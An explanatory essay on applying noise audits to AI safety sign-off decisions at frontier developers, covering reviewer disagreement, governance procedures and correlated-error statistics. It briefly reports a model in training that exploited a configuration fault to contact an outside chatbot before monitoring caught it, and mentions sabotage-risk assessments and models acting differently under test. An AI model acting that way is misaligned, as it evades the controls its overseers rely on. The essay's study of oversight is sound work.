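# Noise audits of safety sign-off at AI developers: measuring how far reviewers disagree on the same release case

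## What noise is and what a noise audit measures

A noise audit is a study in which several professionals independently judge the same cases, to measure how much their judgements differ. Researchers have run such studies on judges, insurance underwriters and investors. Staff at companies that develop advanced AI make similar judgements when they decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. No AI developer appears to have published a noise audit of those decisions.

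A sign-off is a recorded judgement that a model may pass to its next stage, such as internal use or public release. One model may need several sign-offs between training and launch. The release case is the evidence and argument that reviewers read before deciding whether to sign off. It might include test results, a description of the safeguards and a recommendation from the team that built the model. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A release case may contain a safety case or be a looser collection of results.

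Suppose two reviewers at the same developer read the same release case. According to the file, the model refused nearly all dangerous requests in testing, but outside testers got round its safeguards twice in three weeks. The first reviewer approves the release because engineers have since fixed both weaknesses. The second reasons that finding two in three weeks probably means there are more, and rejects it. Both are competent and have followed the company's rules. If the company had given the file to only one of them, the decision would have depended, without anyone knowing it, on who was free that week.

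People sometimes discover disagreement between reviewers by accident. *Noise*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), describes a customer who mistakenly sent the same application to two offices of a financial firm. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. An AI developer would not discover disagreement between its safety reviewers this way, because it has no customers who submit the same model twice.

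Adding a second reviewer does not necessarily reveal how far reviewers disagree. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe a school admissions office where the second reader of each file could see the first reader's ratings. A psychologist advised the office to hide them. The school replied that it used to do so, but had stopped because the readers disagreed so often. Meetings can also hide disagreement. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes how colleagues drift towards the boss's answer when the boss speaks first. If a release meeting opens with the safety lead's opinion, the others could all end up agreeing even if they arrived with different views.

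### Noise, bias and overall error

Noise is unwanted variability in judgements of the same case, while bias is average error in one direction. Some variability is useful. A developer should want the people who look for flaws in a model to try different attacks, but it should not want two reviewers with the same role, evidence and standard to reach opposite verdicts.

Kahneman and colleagues use a shooting range to explain the difference between bias and noise. Shots that cluster away from the bull's-eye show bias, and shots scattered across the target show noise. Someone looking at the back of the target can see the scatter but not the bull's-eye. A noise audit is attractive in practice because the auditor can likewise measure how far reviewers disagree without knowing the correct answer. Its main weakness is that it cannot show whether reviewers who agree are right.

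An example shows how the two kinds of error combine. Three reviewers each estimate what percentage of dangerous requests will get past a model's safeguards after release. Their estimates are 3, 6 and 9 per cent, and the true figure turns out to be 10 per cent.

| Estimate | Error (estimate minus truth) | Error squared | Distance from the average estimate | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
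| 3 | −7 | 49 | −3 | 9 |
| 6 | −4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Average: 6 | −4 | 22 | 0 | 6 |

The bias is the average error, −4 percentage points, and its square is 16. The noise is the standard deviation of the estimates, a measure of their typical distance from their own average. Its square is 6, so the noise is about 2.4 points. The average of the squared errors, which statisticians call the mean squared error, is 22. The three quantities obey the error equation:

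Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

22 = 16 + 6

An auditor who ran this exercise before release would have had only the three estimates, and so could have calculated the noise (6) but not the squared bias (16). If the reviewers had all answered 6 per cent, the audit would have found no noise, but every reviewer would still have underestimated the danger by 4 percentage points.

Reducing noise still improves accuracy when bias remains. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a retailer whose forecasters overestimate market share by 10 points on average, with noise of 10 points as well. Their mean squared error is 200. Cutting either the bias or the noise to 5 points reduces the error equally, to 125. But cutting the noise also raises the share of forecasts that are too high from 84 to 98 per cent, so more forecasters make the same mistake even though their forecasts are more accurate overall.

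Noisy errors also do not cancel out over many decisions. If one reviewer releases a dangerous model and another holds back a safe one, the company has made two mistakes, even though its average strictness may look right.

The error equation applies to predictive judgements, which aim at a true value. Kahneman and colleagues say it does not apply to evaluative judgements, which weigh goods and harms against each other. In their example, a lift manufacturer that underestimates the maximum load wastes money, while one that overestimates it could kill people. Squared error treats two such mistakes of the same size as equal. A safety sign-off contains both kinds of judgement. How often the safeguards will fail is a prediction, and whether that failure rate is acceptable is an evaluation. The equation can therefore be used to score the predictions that inform a verdict, but not the verdict.

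Scatter in the verdicts is still a problem because people expect a developer's decisions to reflect the developer's own standard of acceptable risk. If the verdict depends on who reviews the case, each reviewer is applying a personal standard instead.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the total variation in the judgements that interchangeable reviewers give to the same case. It has several sources, and an audit with more than one case can begin to separate them.

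Level noise arises because some reviewers are stricter than others on average. One reviewer might approve eight release cases out of ten, while a colleague approves four of the same ten.

Pattern noise arises because reviewers rank or weigh particular cases differently, apart from any difference in their average strictness. Two reviewers might have the same approval rate, six cases out of ten, but approve different cases because one worries most about help with cyberattacks and the other about models that behave differently when they detect a test. Comparing their approval rates would not reveal this disagreement.

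Occasion noise is the variation in one reviewer's judgements of the same case at different times. Mood, fatigue or the file the reviewer read just before can cause it. Kahneman and colleagues reported in a 2016 article that when software developers estimated the completion time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 per cent on average. Occasion noise is hard to isolate because people who recognise a case tend to repeat their earlier answer. In an audit where each reviewer sees each case once, it is mixed with pattern noise.

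### The study of federal judges

The best early model for a noise audit comes from criminal law. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a US federal judge, complained that sentences depended heavily on which judge heard the case, but he had only anecdotes as evidence. Kahneman and colleagues report that in a 1974 study of fifty judges, the sentences for one heroin dealer ranged from one year to ten.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues then carried out the first national survey of the question, published as *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981). Interviewers spent about ninety minutes with each of 264 federal district judges between September and November 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Every judge sentenced the same sixteen hypothetical offenders. Each case gave seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, criminal record and role, whether the offender pleaded guilty or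 went to trial, the sum of money, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. The researchers set each fact at one of two extremes and balanced the combinations to estimate each fact's effect separately. Judges could impose any mixture of prison, supervision and fines.

The characteristics of the case explained 45 per cent of the variance in prison time, and the judge's general severity explained 21 per cent. The other 34 per cent came from interactions, mostly because judges reacted differently to the same features. They differed most in their reactions to the crime itself, which suggests that they disagreed about how serious fraud is compared with robbery.

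Forty years later, Kahneman and colleagues converted these shares into years of prison. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and system noise was 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise contributed about equally, at roughly 2.4 years each, because their squares add up to the square of system noise. By the same calculation, two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on an average case. This figure assumes that sentences follow a bell curve and does not appear in the 1981 paper.

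A safety sign-off is more like a judge's decision whether to imprison someone than the decision how long the sentence should be, but the evidence on whether to imprison is harder to interpret. Clancy and colleagues called the disparity in that decision modest, because judges' general severity explained only 10 per cent of the variance. Yet the 208 judges agreed unanimously on prison in just three of the sixteen cases, though a single dissenter was enough to break unanimity. Interactions made up 53 per cent of the variance, and the paper does not show how much of that was disagreement between judges, so the disparity may have been larger than "modest" suggests.

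The judges disagreed far more about the other parts of the sentence. For supervised time, their general severity explained 55 per cent of the variance and the facts of the case explained 1 per cent. For fines, the figures were 38 and 4 per cent. A release approval can also come with conditions, such as extra monitoring or a restricted set of users, and reviewers who agree on whether to approve a release may disagree widely about the conditions.

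The judges seem to have disagreed partly about what a sentence is for. The interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases. A majority named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. Judges who wanted to keep the offender out of society tended to give longer prison terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation. The judges named their goals after passing sentence, so the goals may be justifications rather than causes. Still, AI reviewers could easily split in the same way if one thinks a sign-off certifies that the risk is low and another thinks it certifies only that the new model adds little to the risk from existing ones.

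Using hypothetical cases may distort the amount of noise measured. Clancy and colleagues concede that judges with fuller information might have disagreed less, although they cite research suggesting that sentencing decisions rest on only about five factors. Kahneman and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that real courtrooms are noisier, because extra information gives judges more to differ about. The study cannot show which view is right. It also did not test any judge twice on the same case, so it gives no estimate of occasion noise.

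### The insurance audit

The term "noise audit" entered wider use through work that Kahneman and others did for private companies. In their book, Kahneman and colleagues describe a noise audit at a large, unnamed insurer, where underwriters set premiums for financial risks and claims adjusters estimated the cost of claims. Executives described five representative cases in detail for each group. Employees then assessed two or three cases each, working alone and without knowing that the study concerned disagreement. The book does not give the number of participants, but according to a trade press article, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*, the study took place in 2015 and included 48 underwriters.

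The auditors compared pairs of employees who had judged the same case and expressed the difference between their two figures as a percentage of the figures' average. The median difference was 55 per cent for underwriters and 43 per cent for claims adjusters, while most of the company's executives had predicted 10 per cent or less. A 55 per cent difference means, for example, that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700 for the same risk. One senior executive estimated the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

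In a survey of 828 chief executives and senior managers from various industries, the median estimate of how much similar expert judgements would vary was again 10 per cent. An asset management firm that heard about the findings then asked 42 of its own experienced investors to value one stock from the same one-page description. The median difference between their valuations was 41 per cent.

The 2016 article reports two more audits at financial firms, with about 70 and 50 participants. Executives there had expected differences of 5 to 10 per cent, but the average differences were 48 and 60 per cent. These are averages and the insurer's figures are medians, so they are not directly comparable. The two publications may also describe some of the same clients, in which case they support each other less than two independent sources would.

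These percentages do not predict how much AI safety reviewers would disagree. Premiums and share values are amounts of money, so two people's figures can be 55 per cent apart, whereas reviewers who must either release or hold a model can only agree or disagree. The gap between expected and measured disagreement seems more likely to carry over to AI safety reviewers, because its causes are not specific to insurance. Kahneman and colleagues argued in 2016 that experienced professionals trust their own judgement and respect their colleagues, so they assume those colleagues would agree with them. Among staff with five or more years in the job, average disagreement was 46 per cent at one firm and 62 per cent at the other, almost the same as for staff overall.

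Experts in some fields do agree. Strong chess players assess a position in much the same way, which the article attributes to years of practice with quick, clear feedback. Loan officers lack such feedback because they wait years to see how a loan turns out and almost never learn what became of the applicants they rejected. Release reviewers are in a similar position, since they never learn whether a model they held back would have done harm.

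## Which sign-off decisions can be audited

A noise audit needs a judgement that several people could make from the same evidence and under the same standard. The insurer had dozens of underwriters who could make such a judgement, whereas an AI developer has one chief executive who decides whether to release a model. But that decision follows a chain of smaller judgements that involve more people. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their procedures for an outsider to trace most of the chain, while Google DeepMind's is harder to trace.

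### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its closest equivalent to a release case is the Risk Report, which covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not at each release. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any model that is significantly more capable, or significantly riskier, than those it has already analysed.

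Company experts assess the risks and draft the report. For each threat, they judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of ability that calls for stronger protection) and how much risk remains after the safeguards. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect some of the directors.

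Normally the board and the trust only receive the decision. But the report needs their approval if a major role in the case for going ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other developers' models already create. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy, so that officer may in effect decide whether the argument's role is major, and therefore whether the board and the trust have to approve the report.

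The officer also approves individual development and deployment decisions. Risk Reports appear only a few times a year, so the company can start using a model internally between reports. The next report then has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have normally decided by then. A full outside review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check doesn't cover the substance of the decisions, so Anthropic could pass even if another pair of executives would have reached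 the opposite decision.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development too if it reaches Critical.

The central body is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. It makes a series of judgements about each model:

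- If it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model at all, the group decides.
- Staff run automated tests and send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report. The group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, concludes that it has not, or asks for deeper research.
- If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the protections and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose changes.

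OpenAI's leadership can then approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, which would give an auditor past cases to study.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI added more points at which a model needs approval. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on the document by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage. A model intended for the public therefore needs at least two sign-offs, one before staff use it in their ordinary work and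 one before release.

Training may eventually need its own sign-off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for the practice, so auditors may not find full safety cases for past training runs.

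OpenAI's structure has been changing, so an auditor also has to check who is now responsible for what. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee both appear in the November account. According to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The team's work reportedly went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but confirms that separate leaders now cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, all reporting to one head of safety.

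How a team divides its work matters more to a noise audit than what the team is called. If one senior person is responsible for the biological assessment and another for the cyber assessment, neither can easily stand in for the other. A company could therefore employ many safety experts and still have only one or two who could have written a given part of the release case.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind publishes a Frontier Safety Framework, which defines "critical capability levels" similar to the other companies' thresholds. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after a corporate governance body has found the safety case adequate. It is much less clear how many members of that body read a given safety case, whether they record their views before they discuss it, and who can overrule them. An outsider can therefore tell that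 Google DeepMind makes the same kinds of judgement as its competitors, but not whether it has enough interchangeable reviewers for a noise audit.

### Wording that leaves room for disagreement

Some parts of these procedures involve no judgement. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and a score is either above or below the threshold. Reviewers can disagree when they decide what the score means. OpenAI bases that decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so two reviewers could disagree about the same score because one thinks the test was too easy.

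The standard for safeguards is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry call for a "strong argument" that, for example, people with basic technical training will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using a model. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations regardless of what its competitors do, but its Risk Reports discuss whether it is meeting them. None of these phrases has a numerical threshold. A reviewer who thinks a strong argument should convince a sceptic will reject some cases that satisfy a reviewer who only checks for obvious gaps.

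"Plausible" causes similar trouble, partly because a stricter process often begins only if someone judges a risk plausible. OpenAI's framework applies to a new deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems with so much access and independence that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Some people would call an event plausible if they could not rule it out, while others would want evidence of a specific way it could happen. If the people deciding whether to start the stricter process want that evidence, the model may never reach reviewers who would not have required it.

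Anthropic writes that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". This passage is about different developers, but two reviewers at the same company could differ for the same reason. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Part of the threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and reviewers have to judge whether it is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automation rather than to extra staff or computing power.

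This room for judgement is partly deliberate. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version of the policy attached required protections to each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, instead describes the sort of argument a developer should make, because Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Reviewers can usually agree more easily on whether a listed control is present than on whether an argument is strong, so the change has probably increased the scope for noise, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

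The earlier version also required judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It chose not to rely on those assessments alone and also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

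OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This cautious default probably reduces disagreement in borderline cases, but reviewers can still disagree about whether they have ruled out a crossing.

The same document creates a different problem for an auditor, because its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* uses a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Two reviewers using different definitions could reach different verdicts on the same model without disagreeing about the model itself. An audit would count the difference as noise unless the question specified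 which definition to use.

### Four types of judgement

Most judgements in these procedures fall into four types. In the table, "interchangeable" means the company could have given the case to any of several people and would expect the same answer from each.

| Judgement | Who makes it | Interchangeable reviewers | How often it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model crossed a capability threshold? | Subject experts, then the Safety Advisory Group or Anthropic's two approvers | Some, within each subject | Several times per report or model |
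| How likely is serious harm? | Subject experts | Some, within each subject | For each threat in each report or assessment |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Safety staff, then the Safety Advisory Group or Anthropic's two approvers | Probably the best supply, at OpenAI | At each deployment that needs new safeguards |
| Should the model proceed? | Chief executive or other leaders | Almost none | Once per stage |

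Developers make more threshold judgements than releases, because each assessment covers several thresholds. Anthropic has four capability thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It publishes two to four Risk Reports a year, so it makes at least eight to sixteen threshold judgements. OpenAI has two thresholds in each of three areas, so it makes six judgements for every model its framework covers. Many of these judgements will be obvious, since a model that matches a predecessor already above a threshold has presumably crossed it too. Auditors would learn most from the few cases near a threshold.

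A company may also judge the same model twice. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. The change is not occasion noise, because OpenAI had run more tests in the meantime. To measure noise, an auditor would need to know how several assessors judged the August evidence alone.

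Estimates of the likelihood of harm would suit an audit well if reviewers gave them as numbers. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. In its reports, Anthropic assesses the risk remaining from each threat after safeguards. At both companies, several experts may contribute to one agreed text, which would not record their individual estimates. An auditor would then have to ask each expert for a figure before drafting began.

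Judging whether safeguards are sufficient mixes prediction with evaluation. OpenAI asks the Safety Advisory Group to take into account the risk that other developers' models already create, and to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. Members could agree on every fact and still weigh these considerations differently. They might also agree that a release needs changes but want quite different ones, much as the federal judges differed far more about fines and supervision than about prison.

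The group's members are the most promising panel for a noise audit at either company, because they consider the same reports and have the same task. They are not fully interchangeable, though, because they come from different parts of the company. If OpenAI included a security specialist to press security concerns, some of that member's disagreement with the others would be intentional. An auditor could reduce this problem by asking each member what the group as a whole should recommend.

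OpenAI has also begun to admit outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. Their staff could judge the same cases as the advisory group. But they assess models and do not approve them, so their disagreement with the group would reflect the difference in role as well as noise.

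Anthropic must share each final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, which gives it a large pool of potential readers who already have permission to see the sensitive evidence. Most are probably not qualified to judge a biological threshold, and anyone who has read a final report knows its conclusions. Qualified readers could still judge the evidence for the next report before seeing its draft.

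Very few people have the authority to decide whether to proceed. At Anthropic, two named office-holders decide jointly, so they do not produce separate verdicts. At OpenAI, the leadership decides. Stage reviews make the decision more frequent than it was when only public release counted, but they do not give more people the authority to make it.

Developers also make smaller, more frequent decisions about whether work should continue. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to check it three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after two and a half hours. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* had described a rule that the company halts a flagged process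 if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but whether that rule was already in force is unclear. Judging an alert is not a sign-off, because the model does not move to a new stage. But alerts recur, and a company that monitors its models around the clock probably has several people who might answer one.

### The objection that each release is a one-off decision

A sceptic at an AI developer could accept all this and still argue that a noise audit misses the decision that matters, the final sign-off on a major release, because a single decision can be wrong but not noisy. Major releases are few, and each involves a new model with new abilities, so the company never faces the same case twice. The final decision also belongs to one or two people chosen because the company trusts their judgement. An insurer can compare underwriters because any of them could have handled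 the same customer, but on this view nobody else could have signed off the release.

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that a one-off decision is a repeated decision made only once. One of their examples is President Obama's response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak. He faced that decision once, but an equally capable president, or Obama with different advisers, might have chosen differently on the same facts. Whatever makes people disagree over routine cases also affects unique ones. The only difference is that in a unique case nobody sees what other people would have decided.

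Even though each model is new, an auditor can measure disagreement about its release if enough qualified people judge the same case separately. Each hypothetical offender in the survey of federal judges was also unique, but the researchers could measure disagreement because many judges sentenced each one. There are few releases to draw real cases from, but an auditor can reuse old cases or write new ones.

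The reply is weaker against the point about who decides. An insurance customer gets whichever underwriter is free, so differences between underwriters lead the company to treat similar customers differently, whereas a developer's releases all go to the same chief executive. If that person is stricter than other executives would be, every release is affected in the same direction. The strictness then acts as the company's standard, or as a bias if the standard is wrong, and doesn't show up as scatter within the company. The chief executive's decisions will still vary with mood and the circumstances of the day, but an auditor could measure that only by giving the same person the same case twice without them recognising it, which is hardly realistic for a major release.

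Asking ten other executives to judge the case would therefore show how much the outcome depends on who holds the job. A board choosing a new chief executive or a regulator comparing several developers would want to know that, but it would not show how consistent the present chief executive is.

Disagreement at this level is also not necessarily unwanted. Anthropic's Risk Reports explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and the company leaves the decision to two senior people who are accountable for it. Another executive could give the benefits more weight without anyone having made a mistake. A developer would have to decide how much personal discretion it wants its leaders to have before calling such a difference noise.

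The objection leaves out how much the final decision depends on earlier ones. Suppose a chief executive consistently approves any model whose estimated chance of contributing to a catastrophe is below 1 per cent. One expert would estimate the chance for a new model at 0.5 per cent, and an equally qualified colleague would estimate it at 2 per cent. The company releases the model if the first expert writes the assessment and holds it back if the second does. The decision is noisy even though the chief executive added no noise, and the chief executive cannot tell, because only one of the two estimates is in the file.

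Comments from colleagues might expose the difference, but not reliably, because commenters at Anthropic respond to a draft that already contains an estimate. Someone who would have estimated 2 per cent on their own may see 0.5 per cent, find the reasoning acceptable and suggest a few improvements. The admissions office had the same problem when its second readers could see the first reader's ratings.

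### Which judgements are worth auditing

Judgements about thresholds and safeguards are the best candidates for a noise audit. They recur, they directly affect whether a model proceeds, and more than one person is usually qualified to make them. At OpenAI, an auditor could ask each member of the Safety Advisory Group for a private verdict on the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report before the group meets. At Anthropic, an auditor would do better to ask the experts before they draft the Risk Report, because only two people approve it, and their verdicts would reveal little about how far reviewers disagree.

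An auditor should also ask reviewers to estimate how likely harm is when they give their verdicts. This would add little work and help explain the verdicts. If two reviewers expect the safeguards to fail equally often but disagree about release, they differ over how much risk is acceptable. If their estimates are far apart, they disagree about the facts, and more testing might resolve the disagreement.

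The final decision is a poor subject for an audit, but a developer could ask each of its leaders' advisers independently whether they would approve the release. Their answers would show whether the advice depends on who gives it, though they would not measure noise in the chief executive's own judgement. If nine out of ten advisers favoured release, the choice of adviser would hardly matter, but if they split six to four, a chief executive who had heard from only one of them would have good reason to ask the others.

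Decisions about whether a model needs a full review also deserve an audit. At OpenAI, someone judges whether a new deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and at Anthropic, someone judges whether a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors. These questions are quick to answer, so an auditor could put a dozen of them to the same reviewers in an afternoon. A mistake here could also go unnoticed for longer than one in a full review, because if the first person decides against a review, nobody writes a release case for a second person to question.

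## How shared incentives and shared information hide error

Low noise does not show that reviewers are right, because they may all be making the same mistake. Such shared errors arise when reviewers have the same information, incentives or assumptions. They are a bigger worry at an AI developer than in the survey of federal judges, who sat in different courts and gained nothing from giving a long or a short sentence. Release reviewers work for one company, read results from the same testers and may own shares whose value depends partly on the launch.

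### How shared error reduces scatter

Suppose several reviewers estimate how often a model's safeguards will fail in each of many release cases. Assume for simplicity that each reviewer's errors average to zero across these cases. The variance of those errors, σ², is then their average squared size. The correlation between two reviewers' errors, ρ, measures how closely those errors move together. It is 0 when one reviewer's error on a case doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when both always miss by the same amount in the same direction.

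Each error then has two parts:

Error = shared part + individual part

The shared part is the same for every reviewer on a given case, and its variance is ρσ². The individual part differs between reviewers, and its variance is (1 − ρ)σ². When an auditor compares reviewers on one case, the shared part moves all their estimates equally and so drops out of every difference between them. Only the individual part remains:

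Measured scatter (as a variance) = σ²(1 − ρ)

Averaging the reviewers' estimates does not remove the shared part either. It shrinks the individual part, so the average of n reviewers has an error variance of ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. For n fully independent reviewers the figure would be σ²/n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent reviewers that a panel is really worth:

Effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

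Five reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers. Adding more people helps very little, because at that correlation even a very large panel is equivalent to no more than two independent reviewers.

The table applies both formulas to five reviewers whose individual estimates are typically wrong by 4 percentage points. It gives the scatter and the error as standard deviations, in percentage points.

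| Correlation between errors | Scatter the auditor measures | Typical error of the panel's average | Independent reviewers the panel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 1 |

As the correlation rises, the audit result looks better even though the panel's average becomes less accurate. A developer that judged its reviewers only by how much they disagree would prefer the panel in the bottom row, whose average is no more accurate than one reviewer's judgment.

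The auditor cannot work out ρ from the scatter. A measured variance of 4 is equally consistent with good reviewers who err independently (σ² = 4, ρ = 0) and much worse reviewers who err together (σ² = 16, ρ = 0.75). To tell them apart, the auditor needs some outside knowledge of the right answer, such as a known-answer case. The formulas also leave out any constant bias, which would add to the figures in the table.

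### Three reviewers and an unsafe model

A developer that requires three approvals for a release hopes that if one reviewer misses a flaw, another will catch it. The extra approvals give less protection when the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly passes an unsafe model 20 per cent of the time. If they err independently, the chance that all three pass it is:

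0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

Now suppose that in 10 per cent of unsafe cases something misleads all three at once, for example a faulty test. Each reviewer still errs 20 per cent of the time overall, so the rest of their errors must fall in the other 90 per cent of cases. If q is the chance that a reviewer errs in one of those cases, then:

0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, so q = 1/9

The chance that all three pass the unsafe model is now:

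0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10.1 per cent

Unsafe models get three approvals more than twelve times as often, even though no reviewer has become less accurate. If reviewers were independent, adding a fourth would cut the share of unsafe models that every reviewer approves from 0.8 to 0.16 per cent. With the shared error, that share would stay at about 10 per cent however many reviewers the company added.

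An auditor who tested both panels on a large set of unsafe models would probably draw the wrong conclusion, because the more dangerous panel, whose reviewers share an error, would look more consistent. Its reviewers would disagree on only 27 per cent of the cases, compared with 48 per cent for the independent reviewers.

Shared error also makes a unanimous verdict less reassuring. Suppose one in ten models reaching review is unsafe and reviewers always pass the safe ones. After three approvals, the chance that a model is unsafe is about 1 in 1,100 if the reviewers err independently, and about 1 in 90 if they have the shared error.

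These numbers are invented. No developer appears to have published how often its reviewers make the same error, so the true rate may be higher or lower than the one in ten unsafe cases assumed here. Even at 1 per cent, shared error would account for more than half of the unsafe models that all three reviewers passed.

### Errors in the evidence

A noise audit requires every reviewer to judge the same material, so any mistake in it reaches all of them. Many real reviews also give reviewers the same material. For instance, members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group read a Capabilities Report that other staff have prepared.

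Suppose the evaluation team reports that a model completed 12 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The team allowed the model an hour for each task, and with a day it would have completed 40 per cent. Five reviewers read the report separately and all conclude that the model is below the threshold. They have not influenced one another, but their errors are almost perfectly correlated because they all relied on the same flawed evaluation.

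A summary can also mislead without containing a false statement. If it describes two weaknesses in the safeguards as "resolved" but omits that outside testers had only three weeks to search for weaknesses, reviewers have less reason to suspect that more exist.

One reviewer might go back to the test records, notice the one-hour limit and reject the model. In an audit this would count as noise, even though only that reviewer is right. If the developer responded by telling everyone to rely on the summary, the next audit would find less noise, but the reviews would be worse. An auditor therefore needs to find out why reviewers disagree before advising a developer to reduce the disagreement.

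Outside reviewers could bring in different evidence, but only if they can get it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes limits on the outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees.

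OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. The assessors also have access to some internal models and training processes, so they do not depend entirely on summaries. Still, if a company chooses which employees an outsider talks to, the outsider may miss the same things the company's own reviewers miss.

### Discussion before rating

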